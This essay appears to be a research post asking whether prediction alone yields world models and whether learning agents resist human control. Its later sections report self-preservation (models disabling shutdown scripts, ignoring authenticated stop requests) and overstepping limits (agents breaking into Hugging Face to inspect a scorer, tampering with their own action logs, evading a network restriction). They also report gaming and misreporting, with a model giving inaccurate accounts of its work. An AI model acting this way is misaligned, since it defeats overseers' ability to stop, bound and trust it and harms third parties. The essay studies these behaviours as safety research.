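In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares and flip any of the opponent's discs that they trap between their own. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li, Aspen Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from this game. The model received only a sequence of tokens, one for each move, with no description of the board or of discs changing colour. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), it learned to continue a game reliably with legal moves.

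The network might have done this by memorising which moves tend to follow which. To find out, the researchers trained probes, small programs that read the contents of each square from the network's internal activity. The probes succeeded, but a probe can find information that the network never uses, so the researchers then altered the activity to match a slightly different board. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that the predicted moves changed accordingly, so the network was using its representation of the board.

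Li later co-wrote the definition of a world-model that requires a simple readout, and the first probes didn't fully meet that standard. A linear probe, which only adds up weighted activities, did worse than a more complicated one. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found the reason. The network labels each disc "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of whoever moves next, rather than "black" or "white". A black disc's label therefore changes every turn, so a linear probe for "black" does poorly. A linear probe for "mine" and "yours" works well, and *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that it works even on a network with a single layer.

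Yuan and Søgaard repeated the test with seven language models in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025). All of them learned the board layout, with up to 99% accuracy by a method that needed no labelled examples.

These studies are good evidence that a passive predictor can find a concept that nobody gave it. At least some of the networks learned from games of random legal moves that no one had chosen for their teaching value. But the board is a fairly easy concept to find. Each square is in one of three states, the rules never change, and every legal move depends on the state of the board. Byrnes could accept all this and still doubt that prediction alone would lead to a concept that takes many steps to build.

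### Good predictions without the law behind them

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested whether networks that predict well have learned a structure they can use for other tasks. They trained networks on directions for taxi rides in New York, and the networks nearly always gave legal turns. But the street map the researchers reconstructed from the networks' answers contained streets that don't exist. Closing 1% of the streets cut accuracy from nearly 100% to 67% in one test, although someone who knew the city would have taken another street.

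Networks trained on random sequences formed more accurate world-models than those trained on efficient routes, perhaps because random wandering covers more of the possible turns. Producing this wider coverage didn't require an agent.

Their next study was about planets. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which is enough to predict where a planet will be. Isaac Newton later explained the orbits by a force,

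F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where *m₁* and *m₂* are the masses of two bodies, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. Newton's law also covers tides and falling apples, which Kepler's ellipses do not. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a network to predict orbits and tested whether it had got as far as Newton.

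In a test called an inductive bias probe, the researchers give a trained network a little data on a new task and see how it extrapolates. Many rules fit a few examples, so the rule that the network's predictions follow reflects the biases it already has. The task here was to state the force on a planet. A network that had learned something like Newton's law should have needed only a few examples.

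The network predicted orbits very well, but the forces it predicted did not follow Newton's law. The formula the researchers fitted to those forces made no physical sense and changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

Vafa and colleagues also tested networks that had learned Othello. These tended to extrapolate according to which moves were legal, so they might treat two different boards alike if both allowed the same moves. This is consistent with the earlier studies, because a network can represent the whole board and still rely on something cruder when it learns a new task. But it means finding a concept inside a network is weaker evidence of understanding than it first seems. Networks that did better on the probe also did better when trained on new tasks that depended on the same structure.

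The orbit study suggests that a network can predict well without learning the underlying law. It is much weaker evidence that an agent is needed, because it didn't test a comparable network that could choose its observations, and such a network might also have failed. Newton found the law of gravity without being able to move the planets, although he could choose what to think about. The network's failure to learn a force law may also reflect its training data. If ellipses predict the next position almost perfectly, a more general law can hardly lower the error any further. Adding data on tides and falling apples might have made the general law more useful for prediction.

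### Learning to experiment from recordings

A passive learner might also learn how to experiment. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Andrew Lampinen and colleagues trained networks to imitate recordings of an expert that first intervened on a system to find out what caused what, then used the answer to reach a goal. The networks made no choices of their own until the test, when they found and used causal links that had never appeared in the recordings.

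Imagine recordings of someone working with machines that each have five dials and a needle. She tries each dial, watches the needle, and then uses the dial that moves it. The fourth dial never moves the needle in the recordings, but it does on a new machine. A learner that copied only her final choices would never use that dial, while one that copied her whole procedure would try it and discover that it works.

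Explanations in ordinary language helped in more complicated settings. Language models trained only to predict text could also experiment successfully after reading a few examples with explanations.

Lampinen and colleagues note that active learning can be substantially more effective than passive learning in people, animals and artificial agents, and they expect models that practise acting to develop more robust strategies. Their theoretical argument relies on simplifying assumptions.

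The study gives some support to both sides. The networks learned a general skill without controlling their data, as Bengio and colleagues would hope. But someone had to carry out the recorded experiments, and a network that experiments in the test is a model-building agent. Human writing contains many descriptions of experiments, so training on prediction alone could teach a language model how to be such an agent even if nobody wanted one.

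### What the theorem about general agents proves

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that is good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a world model. The theorem doesn't show whether new concepts require an agent that acts, though people could easily think it does.

The analysis assumes an environment with a finite number of states, all visible to the agent. The agent can get from any state to any other, and the rules never change. The agent receives a goal made of up to *n* steps, such as "find an engineer, then tell her the machine is broken". It has a failure rate *δ* if it succeeds at least 1 − *δ* times as often as the best possible agent. A world-model here gives the probability that each action in each state will lead to each next state.

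The proof gives a way to extract this list from the agent's choices. Suppose that pushing a door opens it 30% of the time. You offer the agent two goals and let it pursue whichever it likes: push the door 100 times and have it open at most *k* times, or push it 100 times and have it open more than *k* times. A perfect agent will choose the second goal as long as *k* is 29 or less, and the first once *k* reaches 30. You can read the probability from the point at which it switches, without looking inside the agent. For an imperfect agent, the error in a probability *P* is at most

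√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For the door and an agent with *δ* = 0.1, the estimate could be off by up to 22 percentage points if the agent can handle 11-step goals, 7 points if it can handle 101-step goals, and 2 points if it can handle 1,001-step goals. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one must still encode the probability to within 6.5 points if it can handle 1,001-step goals.

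Richens and colleagues tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the extracted world-model still became more accurate as the agents learned to achieve longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem.

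The theorem shows that a capable agent must have a world-model, but it does not show that a world-model needs an agent. Under Richens and colleagues' definition, a network that accurately predicts the next state for every action has a world-model, even if it never acts. The agents in their experiment learned from data collected by a random policy, which did not choose actions to get informative observations.

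A second theorem shows that a myopic agent, which cares only about the next step, can be optimal without knowing any of the probabilities. If pushing the door works more often than pulling it, the agent should push, whether pushing works 30% of the time or 90%. So a myopic selector of thoughts could choose well without modelling what its choices would do. A myopic predictor may still have a world-model, because training rewards it for estimating those probabilities.

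The theorem does imply that training an agent to pursue many long goals also trains it to understand its environment, which may include the agent's off-switch.

### Reasoning models as a partial test

Reasoning models come closer to testing Byrnes's claim. Like Dong and colleagues' model, they learn by trial and error which written thoughts lead to correct answers, even if they can't control what they observe.

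Researchers disagree about whether this training gives a model new abilities or only brings out those of the base model. One way to test this is to let both models try a problem many times. If a model has a probability *p* of solving it on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A base model that solves a problem in 2% of attempts will almost certainly solve it at least once in 256 attempts. If reinforcement learning raises its success rate to 80%, the model becomes far more useful, but the base model could already find the solution.

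Yang Yue and colleagues compared language models before and after reinforcement learning in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models solved more problems when given enough attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had made the models better at picking lines of reasoning they could already produce, but had narrowed the range they tried. Mingjie Liu and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *ProRL* (2025), after training a model for longer and on more kinds of task. Their model solved some problems that the base model failed no matter how many attempts it had.

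Lucky guesses complicate these comparisons. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, random guessing has a 63% chance of finding it within 1,000 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore checked some of the reasoning by hand.

The line between bringing out an ability and adding one is also less sharp than the dispute suggests. A language model gives every possible token a nonzero probability, so in principle a base model could write any proof. If a proof is 1,000 tokens long and the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.9, it will write that proof about once in 10^46 attempts. If training raises the probability to 0.999, it will succeed more than a third of the time. A small change at each step can therefore make a proof that was out of reach easy to find. Byrnes's question depends on whether the model can find a new idea with a realistic amount of computing.

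Recent systems do well by that standard. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol has solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, including the cycle double cover conjecture, about covering a network with loops. This is evidence that a system with trained reasoning can do original work. But a hard proof doesn't necessarily require a new concept, because it may combine existing ones in a new way. These results also don't show how much reinforcement learning contributed, since the model learned from an enormous amount of text as well.

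Even if the reinforcement turned out to be essential, the agent's goal could still be as narrow as giving a correct answer. These models also wouldn't settle the question for Byrnes, because he means a more brain-like use of reinforcement.

### Exploring games without instructions

ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes the organisation's first two sets of puzzles, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, as tests of passive intelligence. The solver has to work out the rule from some examples. ARC-AGI-3 instead puts the system in something like a small video game with no instructions. The system has to try actions to find out what they do, work out the aim, and then achieve it. People can solve all the games.

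When the test came out in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.50% (as rescored in April), and The Decoder reported that every frontier model was below 1%. These figures probably understate the models' ability. The forum user momom2 points out that the scoring penalises inefficiency quadratically, so a system that needs twice as many actions as a person gets only about a quarter of the credit.

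By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game, and the Standard one lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, a harness that also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels.

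By late November 2026, ARC Prize listed several models close to or at the maximum. Others that did well on the passive puzzles still did very badly at exploring:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 (July) | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| Inkling 2 Small (November) | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
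| GPT-6.2 (November) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

The same list gives GPT-6's score as 99.95%. The newest scores shouldn't be compared with Astra's 62.7% because, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, results may come from either harness.

The table suggests that working out a rule from given examples and finding it by exploring are partly separate skills, but some of the gap comes from memory. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with software that discarded its reasoning after every action. OpenAI says that keeping the reasoning and condensing old context tripled the score. Memory also made a large difference to Astra. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter and its reasoning effort set to "none". This was 34 points higher than its best score on the Standard harness, which gave it the same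 control over its actions.

ARC Prize observed that Astra turned unfamiliar games into short sets of logical rules and developed its own shorthand to keep track of them. It did this with fixed weights, using only what it had written or kept in memory. This is some support for the participant's claim to Byrnes that a model could learn new concepts by writing notes to itself. But the games rely only on basic knowledge, and learning the rules of one is a much smaller step than rebuilding linear algebra.

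Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* adds that the games are closed and deterministic, unlike most of the world. A perfect score on them also doesn't guarantee reliable work elsewhere. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports complaints that GPT-6.2 Astra interrupts long tasks with strange questions and repeats steps in loops.

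ARC-AGI-3 shows that current systems can build a model of an unfamiliar environment by acting in it, but it can't show that they needed to act, because a system that only predicts can't play. A fairer test for a predictor would be to show it recordings of someone exploring a game and ask it to predict the result of a new action.

### Giving two learners the same data

The most useful experiment would give several learners the same network, the same number of observations and the same amount of computing, and vary only how much control each one has. The computing a learner spends on choosing would have to count towards its total.

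The orbit study could be adapted for this purpose. A light planet and a heavy one launched in the same way will follow almost the same path around a much heavier star, so watching single planets reveals very little about their masses. Putting two planets close together reveals much more, because each one pulls the other off course. Four learners could study simulated solar systems:

- The first watches randomly chosen launches.
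- The second watches launches chosen by a fixed rule, such as spreading the starting points evenly.
- The third is an agent that chooses each launch for what it expects to learn.
- The fourth receives a recording of everything the third one saw, in the same order, but chooses nothing.

The researchers would then give each learner a few examples of forces and see whether it extrapolates according to Newton's law. If the third learner did no better than the second, a fixed rule would be enough, at least in this small world. If the third and fourth both did well and the others failed, an agent would be needed to collect the data, but a passive predictor could learn the concept from its recordings. The experiment would show that control itself helps a learner form the concept only if the third clearly did better than the fourth. The researchers should also train the first learner again with 10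 or 100 times as much data, to find out whether choosing makes a concept possible to learn or only reduces the amount of data needed.

Byrnes's argument is mainly about choosing thoughts, so testing it requires a separate comparison in which every learner has the same observations and can write the same amount of reasoning. His proposal to remove linear algebra from a model's training data would work well for this. One model would learn by reinforcement which thoughts help it answer questions about linear algebra. Another would read the textbooks in a fixed order while ordinary gradient descent updated its weights. Both models' weights would get the same amount of training, and neither model could see the test questions. If only the first model learned to answer them, Byrnes would have much better evidence that new concepts require trial and error over thoughts. If the second did just as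 well, a program that reads in a fixed order would have learned concepts that he thinks require an agent.

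## Evidence on whether learning agents interfere with human control

The other main disagreement is whether an agent inside a predictor would care about anything beyond its own computation. Cohen and Hutter argue that an agent inside a predictor trained only on data would not, but almost all the evidence comes from other kinds of system. The models described below have had further training, partly by reinforcement, and can use tools such as a command line. The tools matter because a model's output becomes an action only through the program that runs it, as *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out. A model without tools could write a command to disable its off-switch, but the command would not be executed.

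### Maths problems and a shutdown notice

In 2025 Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, gave language models simple maths problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, each model received a notice that the computer would shut down. According to *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Palisade's own account, several models changed or disabled the shutdown program so they could finish the problems. OpenAI's o3 did this in 79 of the first 100 runs.

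When Palisade then added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down", three OpenAI models still sabotaged the program in some runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied when given the instruction, while Grok 3 and two Claude 4 models never resisted shutdown, even without the instruction.

Some readers objected that the instructions conflicted, since a model that shuts down can't finish its task. Palisade tried prompts that made clear which instruction took priority. Resistance fell, but OpenAI's codex-mini still prevented shutdown in 47% of runs when told to allow it "even if you have not completed the task".

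Palisade later tested 13 models. Thorstad reports that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. A request to allow shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction. Thorstad points out that most of the remaining resistance came from Grok 4, and that nothing the models did in the experiment would have harmed anyone.

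### Conflicting instructions

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) describes a similar experiment with a stricter measure. The researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro that asking for the next problem would shut it down. They counted it as complying only if it asked immediately, so even looking at the shutdown program first was a failure.

By this measure, Gemini complied in 7% of 1,000 runs. When the researchers warned it that it might have to shut down, it complied in 84%. They then told it that shutdown took priority over everything else and to comply by asking for the next problem. (In some earlier runs it had apparently tried to comply by doing nothing.) With these instructions it complied every time, even when they added that a newer model would replace it. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time.

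If a model doesn't resist in 1,000 runs, we still can't conclude that it never resists. A model that resists in 0.3% of runs has a 5% chance of not resisting in any of 1,000 runs.

Gemini's written reasoning suggests that it was trying to finish what it took to be its main task. The reasoning also often mentioned a possible trick. In 33% of the runs where Gemini had no warning and failed to comply, the reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge. Google DeepMind concluded that the experiment provides little evidence of a drive to survive.

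A commenter on Google DeepMind's article argued that this explanation overlooks the concern about instrumental goals. The commenter said the model could infer that shutting down would stop it from finishing its task, which is the reasoning that worries people, and a clear instruction may only have outweighed it. Another participant replied that trying to finish one task is different from a general tendency toward self-preservation. The first commenter saw no real difference, since the same reasoning would apply to many other tasks.

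The most informative result comes from a control experiment in which Google DeepMind asked the models to shut down after they had submitted their answers. All three complied every time. Shutdown could no longer interfere with the task, but a model that valued its own survival would still have had a reason to resist. The models therefore seem to act like the agent with a short horizon in the earlier shutdown example. This is reassuring about a survival drive, but less reassuring about agents that work on one task for weeks.

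Reinforcement learning may also explain the behaviour. A commenter on Palisade's article suggested that reasoning models act as if someone will grade them at the end of each task. The commenter rewrote the prompt as a scoring rule. A model earned points for finishing the problems, but if it received a shutdown notice, it earned points only for shutting down. Telling the model it would never run again made no appreciable difference to how often it resisted.

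### Stop requests during ordinary work

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in more ordinary situations. They took recordings of AI agents doing programming work, inserted a request to stop, and asked a model what it would do next. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or check the digital signature to see whether the request came from the authorised operator. They ran 63,000 tests on seven models, using two sets of benchmark tasks and one set of conversations with real developers.

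The models failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on one benchmark, 3.6% on the other and 1.4% in the real conversations. The table shows results for the second benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2. The last column is from a separate test in which the agent should have carried on, because the stop request was unauthorised and the researchers had hidden it in a file or query result that the agent read.

| Model | Failed to stop when it could check the request | Failed to stop when it could not | Stopped for a hidden request |
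|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

The table shows why a failure to stop is hard to interpret. An outsider can easily sabotage an agent that obeys every stop request, so ignoring some requests is sensible. Gemini almost always stopped when it should have, but it also stopped for most of the hidden requests.

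But doubts about who sent the request don't explain every failure. In the real conversations, 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed from the signature that the request was genuine. Over all 63,000 tests, this happened about 0.5% of the time. In one case, Kimi confirmed that a scheduled shutdown was genuine, then postponed it because a finished fix had not been submitted. Another time, Kimi treated a budget warning with an instruction to stop as a reason to work faster.

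On the benchmarks, most models that failed to stop issued the next command without refusing or asking for more time. A monitor that checked only for refusals would have missed most of these failures.

An agent that talked its operator out of ever sending a stop request would get a perfect score on this test. The models also couldn't tamper with anything, because the researchers blocked their commands. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only goals given in the prompt, so the results don't show how a model would act on a goal it acquired in training.

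### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability, but Hugging Face was not part of the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, which evaluates advanced AI systems, is based on six days that two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent at OpenAI. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

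Each agent had to break into a target program by exploiting one particular flaw. The benchmark's creators estimate that this is impossible for 30% to 40% of the targets, and agents with impossible tasks often looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

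The agents soon worked out how to produce the required answers without exploiting the flaw. But they had read the benchmark's published description and believed that the scorer would also check how they got their answers. They broke into Hugging Face largely because they hoped to find records showing how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI hadn't set up any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

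METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The AI labeled 97 of them as seeking access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 as looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts. When it picked one main goal for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. METR didn't check these labels carefully, and its analysis relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack.

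### Whether information-seeking caused the attack

The attack is a real case of agents doing something seriously unauthorised to get information. But they sought it mainly to pass a test, so they weren't knowledge-seekers of the kind Orseau studied. An agent whose only goal was knowledge would have had no special interest in the scorer.

Some of their behaviour looks more like curiosity. The analysis found signs of opportunistic exploration in 44 of the 100 agents. METR says many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them and hoped to find something interesting to share. One coordinating agent thought Hugging Face's computers probably had no connection to its task, but still assigned other agents to look for one.

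This last case bears on Cohen and Hutter's argument because an agent may act on a possibility it considers very unlikely if trying carries almost no penalty. In the earlier example, the attention director expected to gain about 0.0001 from trying to obtain a processor, so a penalty of 0.05 deterred it. With a penalty of 0.00005, it would have tried.

Other things contributed to the attack. The task was to hack something, and OpenAI had switched off GPT-5.6 Sol's usual safeguards against hacking for the test. Many agents had an impossible task and days to work on it. The analysis found that 25 of the 100 were following another agent's assignment or taking on part of a shared job, and a researcher told METR that training had taught the agents to collaborate in some situations. METR didn't investigate how training had led to the behaviour as a whole.

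An experiment in a properly isolated copy of the test could separate some of these causes. One group of agents would get a full description of the scorer, another would get only solvable tasks, and a third would face the original conditions. If the first group stopped attacking other systems while the third continued, the search for information would be the likely cause. If only the second group stopped, the impossible tasks would matter more.

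The agents generally understood that the attack was outside their task. METR quotes one that reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few showed some restraint. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset. But at most six of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contain any thought of alerting a person, and no agent alerted anyone.

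The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and at least 96 transcripts contain small tests of this. These attempts seem to have been aimed at the automated scorer rather than at people. But people use the same kind of record to supervise agents, so the technique could still undermine human control.

### Agents that ended their own runs

A few of these agents risked a permanent crash to test something for the others, and one chose to end its run with a great deal of time left to help the group learn about the scorer. Another gave its notes to a new agent that had the same task and more time. These agents partly resemble the one described earlier that wanted somebody, not necessarily itself, to have the knowledge.

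People can't stop a group like this by switching off one agent, but switching off many at once seemed to work. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at about the same time. METR thinks something outside the agents probably ended their runs. The attack then died down, and Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

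We don't know whether the agents would have resisted if they had expected this. OpenAI has said that agents broke into more of its own systems after 13 July, a period METR didn't investigate.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In tests, the model sometimes went beyond its task without asking and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done.

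The model had also become better at finishing difficult tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes Jain's view that it is hard to balance pushing through obstacles against staying within limits. Soares similarly predicted that an AI would learn to overcome obstacles more easily than it would learn restraint. But this evidence comes from one model, the reports give no failure rates, and OpenAI is still investigating the cause. OpenAI also found the problem before release and could act on it.

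According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, a different model, an agent still in training that was supposed to work offline, got around a network restriction on 20 September and reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes. The company succeeded in stopping the training run, but only about two and a half hours later, which gave the agent plenty of time to act. OpenAI then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had added more safeguards.

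Mint also reports that the UK AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra, the earlier model that OpenAI did release, was more likely than its predecessors to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. But more capable models aren't always worse at following instructions. In the earlier shutdown experiments, a simple request to allow shutdown worked much better on GPT-5 than on Grok 4.

### What would test a pure predictor

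These results do little to support or undermine Cohen and Hutter's argument, because agents with tools already see their actions affect the outside world. The Hugging Face attack does show that a narrow goal is not enough to make an agent safe. Most of the agents were trying to pass a single test, and they broke into another company's computers to do it. The safety of an attention director therefore depends mainly on whether it believes its choices have no outside effects.

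None of these studies tested a base model, though one commenter on Palisade's article wondered whether a base model might already tend to avoid shutdown. Nor did any of them identify goals inside a network. Google DeepMind's interpretability team read Gemini's written reasoning, which may leave out part of what led to its actions. Palisade said it could not directly observe how the models reasoned.

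Researchers could give a base model the beginning of a transcript from Palisade's experiment and see how it continues. If it wrote about sabotage as often as o3 committed it, the behaviour would probably come from imitating human writing, which includes many stories about machines that resist being shut down. If it almost never did, further training would be the more likely source. But neither result would reveal the goals of an attention director inside the base model, because a good predictor should write about sabotage whenever that is the most likely continuation, whatever its goals.

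The experiment proposed earlier, in which a pointless calculation switches on a second processor, would be a better test of Cohen and Hutter's view. It needs a control, since a predictor might run the calculation only because it had just read about it. Half the time, the text could say that the calculation switches on a lamp instead. Suppose the predictor then runs it on 2% of hard questions after reading about the lamp and 3% after reading about the processor. With 10,000 questions of each kind, this difference would be much too large to be chance. If the difference was also larger on harder questions, where extra computing would help more, that would be strong evidence against Cohen and Hutter.

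Researchers could also examine the network's internal representations, as they did with Othello-GPT's representation of the board. If they found a representation of the link between the calculation and the processor, they could alter it and see whether the predictor's choice of calculations changed. If only the predictor's answers to questions about processors changed, the representation would be part of the world-model but would not be guiding the director.

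Cohen and Hutter hold that a system needs to see its choices affect the world before it will plan around such effects. The best evidence for this view would be a predictor that could explain exactly how running the calculation would get it another processor, but still never ran it. Researchers could also train a copy of the same base model to use tools, then give both models the test. If only the copy ran the calculation to get the processor, this would also support the view.
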